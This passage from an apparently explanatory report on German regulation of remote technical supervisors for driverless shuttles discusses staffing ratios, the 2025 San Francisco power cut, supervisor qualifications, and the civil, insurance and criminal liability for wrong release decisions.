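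Researchers could test this fairly easily by mixing a few dangerous proposals into a long series of safe ones and counting how many the participants release. The dangerous proposals would have to be rare, because participants who expect them often will look more carefully than they would at work. Keepers could run the same test in their own control rooms with recorded scenes. In the meantime, the vehicle's safety functions provide some protection, but they cannot protect a pedestrian whom the vehicle has failed to detect.

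### Staffing figures from real fleets

German projects do not yet show how many vehicles one remote supervisor handles in daily service. *Bericht aus Deutschland* (Ortgiese, 2025) lists several passenger projects, including MINGA in Munich and ALIKE in Hamburg, which involves the Volkswagen company MOIA. It notes that projects differ in, among other things, how they organize technical supervision. Another passenger project, KIRA, uses on-demand vehicles in the Rhine-Main region. While a project is still a trial with a supervisor on site, any ratio of vehicles to supervisors announced for later service is only a plan.

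American companies have more experience. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for about 15 to 20 vehicles. Schrank and colleagues cited this figure to support their cautious conclusion that one person might assist several vehicles, as long as that person does not have to deal with them simultaneously. The figure is the company's own, and Cruise's use of this ratio does not prove that it was safe.

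Waymo gave a more recent figure in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey. It had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about one assistant for every 43 vehicles. Some vehicles would have been charging or parked, so the number on the road per assistant was lower. The figure excludes other staff, such as the people who collect stranded cars.

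| Figure | What it counts | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicles per on-site supervisor in a German trial, in practice | Consequence of the legal rule |
| 1 to 3 | Simultaneous requests per person, according to Colley and colleagues | Suggestion from an experiment |
| 5 | Vehicles per person, according to Coventry University | Research finding reported by the university |
| 15 to 20 | Cruise vehicles per remote assistant in 2023 | Company statement |
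| About 43 | Waymo vehicles in the fleet per assistant on duty in 2026 | Calculated from a company statement |

Waymo's staffing ratio limits how much help its vehicles can have needed. If all 3,000 had been on the road, each could have occupied an assistant for at most 2.3 percent of the time, or about 80 seconds an hour. A German fleet with the same ratio could not rely on more help than that per vehicle, and its supervisors would also have to investigate and document every stop.

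### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to proceed. A few such requests are manageable on an ordinary day, but that evening they came from vehicles all over the city, and some vehicles waited at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it the next day.

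A few days later, Waymo said that its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals that Saturday. It also admitted that a spike in requests had created a backlog and that slow responses had contributed to congestion. The count and the explanation come from Waymo, though the stalled vehicles were visible to anyone on the street.

A small share of difficult crossings would have been enough to cause the backlog. If one in ten of 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the assistants would have had almost 12 hours of extra work within a single evening. (The one in ten is invented, since Waymo did not publish the number of requests.)

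Waymo mainly changed the vehicles. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. A software update would tell vehicles about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights more decisively. The company also announced improvements to its emergency procedures. The vehicle changes were sensible because they reduced the number of requests instead of trying to answer all of them faster. But they also removed a human check when traffic is unusually confused, so their safety depends on how well the software handles it.

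In Germany, a power cut could be harder to resolve. Road signs govern priority when traffic lights are out, so a vehicle that can read the signs and the traffic needs no release from the supervisor. But if it cannot work out how to proceed and enters the minimal-risk state, the usual investigation must take place before it can continue, and a vehicle without a steering wheel and pedals must wait for the supervisor even if new software arrives. Before the service opens, a keeper should test whether its vehicles can cross an intersection whose traffic lights are out without stopping for help, and approving authorities should ask for the result.

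### Whether the job needs an engineer

The DLR experiment shows that young engineers and technicians can handle simple requests. It had no comparison group, so it does not establish that other people cannot. Schrank and colleagues recommended examining whether people without the legal qualification could do the work.

Colley and colleagues found weak evidence that people without an engineering degree could do the work. None of their participants had experience with remote control, and for more than half of them a high-school diploma was the highest qualification. They still managed to guide vehicles through roadworks, especially when they only had to choose a path. But their task differed from that of the DLR's engineers, so the two groups' performance can't be compared. Neither experiment included diagnosing a fault, which is where an engineering education is most likely to help.

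Dix and colleagues called the list of degrees in the transport ministry's draft ordinance premature and wanted experts to analyze the job first and derive the qualifications from that. They compared the supervisor to an air traffic controller with less time, less distance between vehicles and no pilot to talk to. They also suggested a test of local knowledge and a limit on the area a supervisor covers, for example 30 kilometers around the control room. These rules would favor a bus dispatcher over an aerospace graduate, but they would also prevent small towns from sharing a distant control room.

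*Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?* defined the supervisor's tasks before distributing roles, as the psychologists had asked, and treated normal operation and faults separately. Its researchers reviewed control centers for buses, trains and aircraft and held a workshop with developers. This is a good starting point for deciding who needs which skills, but a workshop cannot establish how well a particular group performs.

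The Federal Highway Research Institute has published recommendations for a related job. Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025), in *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, interviewed 19 experts about what *remote drivers* should be able to do, compared the rules for other kinds of driving and discussed the results in a workshop. They found hardly any scientific publications on the subject, so their recommendations rest on expert opinion. Several of them also make sense for supervisors:

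- a separate test of whether the person can recognize relevant information on a screen;
- a final examination by someone who did not take part in the training;
- a complete ban on alcohol and other intoxicants at work;
- a system for recording and evaluating incidents.

An independent examiner would be especially valuable because the manufacturer currently decides whether its own customer's staff have passed. A limit on working time also makes sense for both jobs, but the right limit could differ because steering continuously and waiting for an alarm tire people in different ways.

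Other recommendations for remote drivers do not apply to technical supervisors. Maag and colleagues wanted remote drivers to meet the medical standards for bus and truck drivers and suggested checking how well they keep in lane. A remote driver who faints leaves a moving vehicle without a driver, but a supervised shuttle keeps driving itself and stays in its lane without the supervisor's help. It is less clear whether their proposed three years of driving experience should apply. Experience should help a supervisor judge an oncoming car, but they did not test this on people who look at a screen and never steer.

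The degree requirement creates practical difficulties. Fischer and colleagues listed the qualification of supervisory staff among the regulatory challenges in their shuttle project. They also found that the process for approving supervisors was unclear and might differ from state to state. The research gives little reason to require a degree of every supervisor. It also does not justify dropping the requirement for technical expertise, since nobody has compared how engineers and others handle difficult faults. A practical examination with faults, several simultaneous requests and a few unsafe proposals would test the necessary skills more directly than a degree requirement does.

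### Why no fixed ratio follows from the research

The available evidence could support a legal ratio of 5, 20 or 43 vehicles per person. The figures differ so much partly because they count different things and partly because some vehicles need help more often than others.

Dix and colleagues cited two figures that illustrate the second point. Test vehicles in California had 2.72 system failures per 100 kilometers, while another source reported one safety-critical perception error per 288 miles, or about 463 kilometers. A shuttle averaging 20 km/h would have a problem about every two hours at the first rate and every 23 hours at the second. Both figures are old, they measure different events, and neither measures requests to a supervisor. But if one of them did match a fleet's request rate, planning with the other would put staffing off by more than a factor of twelve.

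The *Teleoperations Control Center*, a simulator at the Technical University of Munich, is meant to help researchers study how many vehicles one person can oversee and how this affects workload and safety. Any study's result will be specific to the vehicle, console and street network tested, and a software update can make it obsolete.

Schrank and colleagues recommended giving remote assistants a small set of tasks at first and adding others gradually while monitoring safety and performance. The same caution makes sense for the number of vehicles. Before an authority relaxes an initial limit, the keeper should have to show that waits are short and that its staff still refuse unsafe proposals at the end of a long shift. Short waits alone could mean that staff are approving every proposal immediately.

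## Who answers for a wrong decision

A supervisor who approves the vehicle's proposals too readily will eventually approve a dangerous one. Suppose a supervisor lets a shuttle pull out around a parked van, and it injures a cyclist in the oncoming lane. The cyclist may have claims under the Road Traffic Act (StVG), product liability law and general tort law. *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge* (Schwartz, 2025), a dissertation on liability for self-driving vehicles, discusses all three together.

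| Who pays | Main legal basis | What the cyclist has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Section 7 StVG | The operation of the shuttle caused the injury |
| Technical supervisor | Section 823 of the Civil Code (BGB) | The supervisor was at fault, and this caused the injury |
| Manufacturer | Product Liability Act | The shuttle had a defect, and this caused the injury |

### The keeper pays without fault

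Under section 7 of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, the keeper must compensate anyone injured by the vehicle's operation and pay for damaged property. The keeper is liable whether the supervisor, the software or nobody made a mistake. The only general defense is force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside that nobody could have prevented. A careless release or a frozen camera picture does not count as force majeure, because it is part of running a driverless vehicle.

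The StVG normally exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from this strict liability. Parliament removed the exemption for vehicles driving autonomously because it would have covered many early shuttles. It also applied the higher liability limits for automated driving to these vehicles. The limits for one accident are 10 million euros for deaths and injuries and 2 million for property damage, twice the usual amounts. In paid passenger transport, the limit for injuries rises by 600,000 euros for each injured passenger after the eighth. If a driverless bus crashed and injured 20 paying passengers, the limit would be 17.2 million euros.

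A wrongful refusal rarely leads to such a claim. A passenger who misses a flight because the supervisor would not release a safe maneuver has suffered no injury or property damage, and can at most rely on the contract with the transport company. But a stationary shuttle can also cause an accident. If a motorcyclist hits it, the keeper may have to pay, because German courts generally treat a vehicle stopped in traffic as still in operation.

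If the shuttle collides with a car, section 17 divides the damage between the two keepers according to how much each vehicle contributed. A keeper can escape this division if the accident was unavoidable, which requires that both the keeper and the driver took all reasonable care. The provision does not mention the supervisor, so on a literal reading the keeper could use this defense even if the supervisor was careless. The better reading is that the supervisor's carelessness rules out the defense, because the keeper must ensure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks.

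### Why the presumption of fault does not reach the supervisor

Section 18 StVG makes a driver liable alongside the keeper unless the driver can show that he or she was not at fault. This presumption of fault does not apply to the technical supervisor, because a vehicle that is driving itself has no driver.

The supervisor's release can set the shuttle in motion much as a driver would, but that is not enough for a court to apply section 18 by analogy. German courts also need an unintended gap in the law, and there is none here. The federal government argued against stricter liability for supervisors in its 2021 reply to the Bundesrat, and parliament then left section 18 unchanged.

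The presumption does apply when a supervisor or helper takes over a defective shuttle manually. That person is then an ordinary driver, even when walking beside the shuttle with a remote control.

### The supervisor's own fault

Under section 823(1) BGB, anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person must pay compensation. A supervisor is negligent if they take less care than a competent supervisor would in the same situation. Failing to act is enough if the supervisor had a duty to act, and section 1f(2) StVG imposes several such duties. The StVG's limits on compensation do not apply to this claim, so a supervisor could in principle owe more than the keeper owes under section 7.

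The cyclist must prove the negligence, which is difficult without knowing what happened in the control room. Section 1g(7) StVG lets people involved in a claim demand from the keeper the stored data they need. The wording also covers data needed to defend against a claim, so supervisors should be able to use the provision too. Section 15(2) of the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV) reserves the data for authorities, but an ordinance cannot take away a right that an Act grants.

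The stored data do not expressly include the pictures the supervisor saw. A keeper that wants to be able to show whether a release was careful should therefore save them, as far as data protection law allows.

### When the manufacturer is liable

The manufacturer is liable under the Product Liability Act for injuries caused by a defect, even if it was not at fault. Kleemann and Arzt (2023) distinguish defects in manufacturing, instructions and design. For example, a badly fitted camera on one shuttle would be a manufacturing defect. A manual with no warning about a blind spot would be an instruction defect, and a camera layout that leaves cyclists out of view on every shuttle would be a design defect.

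The motoring club ACE doubts that product liability helps much, because it is hard to prove a malfunction in road traffic. In its example, a computer-controlled vehicle collides with one driven by a human. The collision alone does not prove a defect, because people do not always react in ways a computer can predict. ACE also points out that manufacturers' liability under section 823 BGB depends on fault. This objection is weaker, because German courts have long required a manufacturer to disprove its fault once the injured person has proved the defect.

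Proving a defect should become easier under EU Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product. A court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Shuttles already on the market by then remain under the old rules.

The manufacturer can still be liable when the supervisor makes a mistake. If the supervisor overlooks a cyclist whom the shuttle should also have detected, both errors contribute to the harm. The cyclist can claim full damages from either side, and the two sides then divide the amount between themselves.

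### Insurance and recourse by the employer

Compulsory motor insurance traditionally covers a vehicle's keeper, owner and driver. A technical supervisor is none of these, unless the keeper takes on the role. Parliament therefore added a sentence to section 1 of the Compulsory Insurance Act (*Pflichtversicherungsgesetz*) in 2021. The federal government's draft of that sentence required the keeper to take out and maintain liability insurance "auch für eine Person der Technischen Aufsicht" (also for a person of the technical supervision).

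The injured cyclist can claim directly from the insurer without first working out whether the keeper or the supervisor made the mistake. The insurer also pays for gross negligence, but not for harm the insured person caused intentionally.

The phrase "a person of the technical supervision" is broad enough to include a helper who releases maneuvers but does not expressly mention helpers. A keeper should have the insurer confirm in writing that the policy covers everyone in the control room, including an outside provider's staff.

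Insurance also leaves the employer with little to recover from the supervisor after an injury. It does not prevent a claim for damage to the employer's own shuttle, for which the labor courts use a sliding scale:

- For slight negligence, the employee pays nothing.
- For ordinary negligence, employer and employee share the loss, depending on factors such as the employee's pay and the danger of the work.
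- For gross negligence, the employee usually pays in full, but courts often reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to the salary.

The employer has to prove that the supervisor was at fault. If a supervisor misjudges a gap and causes 40,000 euros of damage to the shuttle, the employer will recover at most part of that sum from the supervisor. Courts also consider whether the employer could have insured the shuttle against such damage. If an outsider's claim exceeds the insurance cover, the supervisor can ask the employer to take over the same share it would bear for damage to the shuttle.

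### Mistakes by helpers

When a helper releases a dangerous maneuver, the supervisor still has the duty to assess it, but German tort law does not make supervisors liable for every mistake a colleague makes. Supervisors are liable if they were careless themselves, for example by letting a helper continue after several unsafe releases. Helpers are liable for their own negligence.

The keeper's strict liability also covers helpers' mistakes. For damage above the StVG's liability limits, section 831 BGB makes an employer liable for harm that its staff unlawfully cause at work, unless it proves that it chose and supervised them carefully. Passengers with a contract are in a better position, because section 278 BGB treats the fault of the people who carry out the contract as the transport company's own.

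The federal government went further in its memorandum, writing that keepers who delegate the supervisor's tasks must normally accept responsibility for that person's fault. But the draft required the keeper to *perform* those tasks, while the Act requires the keeper to *ensure* that someone performs them. A keeper who appoints a supervisor is therefore no longer clearly delegating its own duty, which weakens the government's argument outside contracts.

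### Fines and criminal law

Section 24(1) StVG allows fines of up to 2,000 euros for breaches of the AFGBV, including its rules for supervisors, but only where the ordinance lists the breach as an offense. Section 17 AFGBV lists five groups of offenses:

- operating a vehicle without an operating permit;
- failing to give the KBA documents or information;
- operating a vehicle without an approved area, or while the permit or approval is suspended;
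- failing to give the keeper the operating manual or other required documents;
- activating driving functions later without approval.

None of these is aimed at the technical supervisor. There is no fine for releasing a maneuver without looking, skipping the investigation after a stop or employing too few supervisors. A supervisor who knowingly helps keep the shuttles running during a suspension could still be fined, because German law on administrative offenses also covers people who intentionally take part in someone else's offense.

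The StVG does not fill the gap. Its offense of driving without a license (section 21) applies to drivers and to keepers who order or allow it, while its drunk-driving offense (section 24a) applies only to drivers. A supervisor who works with 0.8 grams of alcohol per liter of blood therefore does not commit the section 24a offense, although a bus driver with the same level would. The authority can treat the supervisor as unreliable, and the employer can dismiss them, but a specific offense would be a clearer deterrent.

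The technical supervisor is subject to general criminal law, like everyone else. Negligent bodily harm carries a fine or up to three years in prison, and negligent homicide a fine or up to five years. A prosecutor must show that the supervisor breached a duty of care, that the harm was foreseeable, and that proper conduct would have prevented it. If the supervisor reacted too late, the prosecutor must also show a legal duty to prevent the harm, which a supervisor on duty will normally have.

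Someone who works at a desk can still be prosecuted for a wrong decision. In December 2016, a court in Traunstein sentenced the train controller in the Bad Aibling collision to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide and bodily harm.

### Three accidents

Suppose the supervisor's camera picture freezes for four seconds and shows an empty lane. The supervisor approves the maneuver, and the shuttle, which also fails to detect the cyclist, hits the cyclist. The keeper is strictly liable. The supervisor is not at fault if the picture looked normal, but may be if the console displayed a clear warning or the clock in the picture had visibly stopped. The manufacturer is probably liable, since the system should not present an old picture as live. If another company made the console and the fault lies there, that company may be liable too. The keeper's insurer would pay the cyclist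 and could then try to recover the money from those companies.

The supervisor is reading messages and clicks "approve" without looking as soon as the alarm sounds, although the cyclist is plainly visible. This is at least ordinary negligence and probably gross negligence. The supervisor is liable alongside the keeper and could be prosecuted for negligent bodily harm. If the keeper rewarded staff for fast approvals, the keeper is also at fault.

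The result changes if the victim is a child whom the van completely hid from every camera. A supervisor who approves the maneuver without looking is just as careless, but a careful supervisor would have seen an empty lane and approved it too. The carelessness did not cause the injury, so the supervisor is not liable, but the keeper still is.

Suppose one supervisor is overseeing 80 shuttles at rush hour. A shuttle stops just behind a bend and sends a request for help, but the supervisor is dealing with smoke in another shuttle. Twelve minutes later, a motorcyclist hits the stationary shuttle. The supervisor was right to deal with the smoke first and is not liable for the lack of a second supervisor on duty.

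The keeper is strictly liable and, if the overload was foreseeable, also at fault for employing too few people. If the keeper is at fault, the motorcyclist can claim more than the StVG's limits, although their own speed may reduce the amount. A manager who knew that requests regularly went unanswered could face prosecution. Companies cannot be criminally punished in Germany, but a court can fine the company up to 5 million euros if a senior manager negligently commits a crime by breaching the company's duties. The authority would have to revoke the approval if releases and deactivation are no longer guaranteed.

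An excessive workload does not always excuse a supervisor's wrong decision. A supervisor who has known for weeks that the job is impossible and said nothing may be negligent for continuing to accept it. Supervisors should report an overload in writing and ask the keeper to take shuttles out of service.

### Too much personal risk or too little?

Marion Jungbluth of the consumer federation objected in 2021 that the technical supervisor, the person closest to the vehicle's operation, would escape liability under the Road Traffic Act (StVG). The government considered stricter liability unjustified because supervisors can intervene in only a few ways.

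Extending section 18 to supervisors would help injured people very little. A driver's liability under section 18 has the same limits as the keeper's, and the same insurer would normally pay for both. An injured cyclist would gain a second person to sue but usually no more money. For damage above the limits, the cyclist would still have to prove fault under section 823 BGB. The government therefore had the better argument on compensation, although a supervisor's few powers can do serious harm.

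Jungbluth's concern is more convincing for fines. A supervisor can ignore the duty to assess maneuvers for months without committing an administrative offense, as long as nobody gets hurt. The ministry could change this by adding offenses to section 17 AFGBV, which section 24 StVG already allows with the Bundesrat's consent. The new offenses should include appointing too few supervisors, since otherwise only the employee would risk a fine.

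Supervisors arguably also carry too much risk. Insurance covers compensation but does not protect them from prison, and their decisions depend on cameras, software and staffing that other people choose. Criminal law takes this dependence into account by requiring personal fault. Supervisors should not be exempt from criminal law, because a release is useful as a safety check only if the person giving it has to take care. They would be better protected if keepers saved the images behind each release, because a careful supervisor could then prove what was on the screen.
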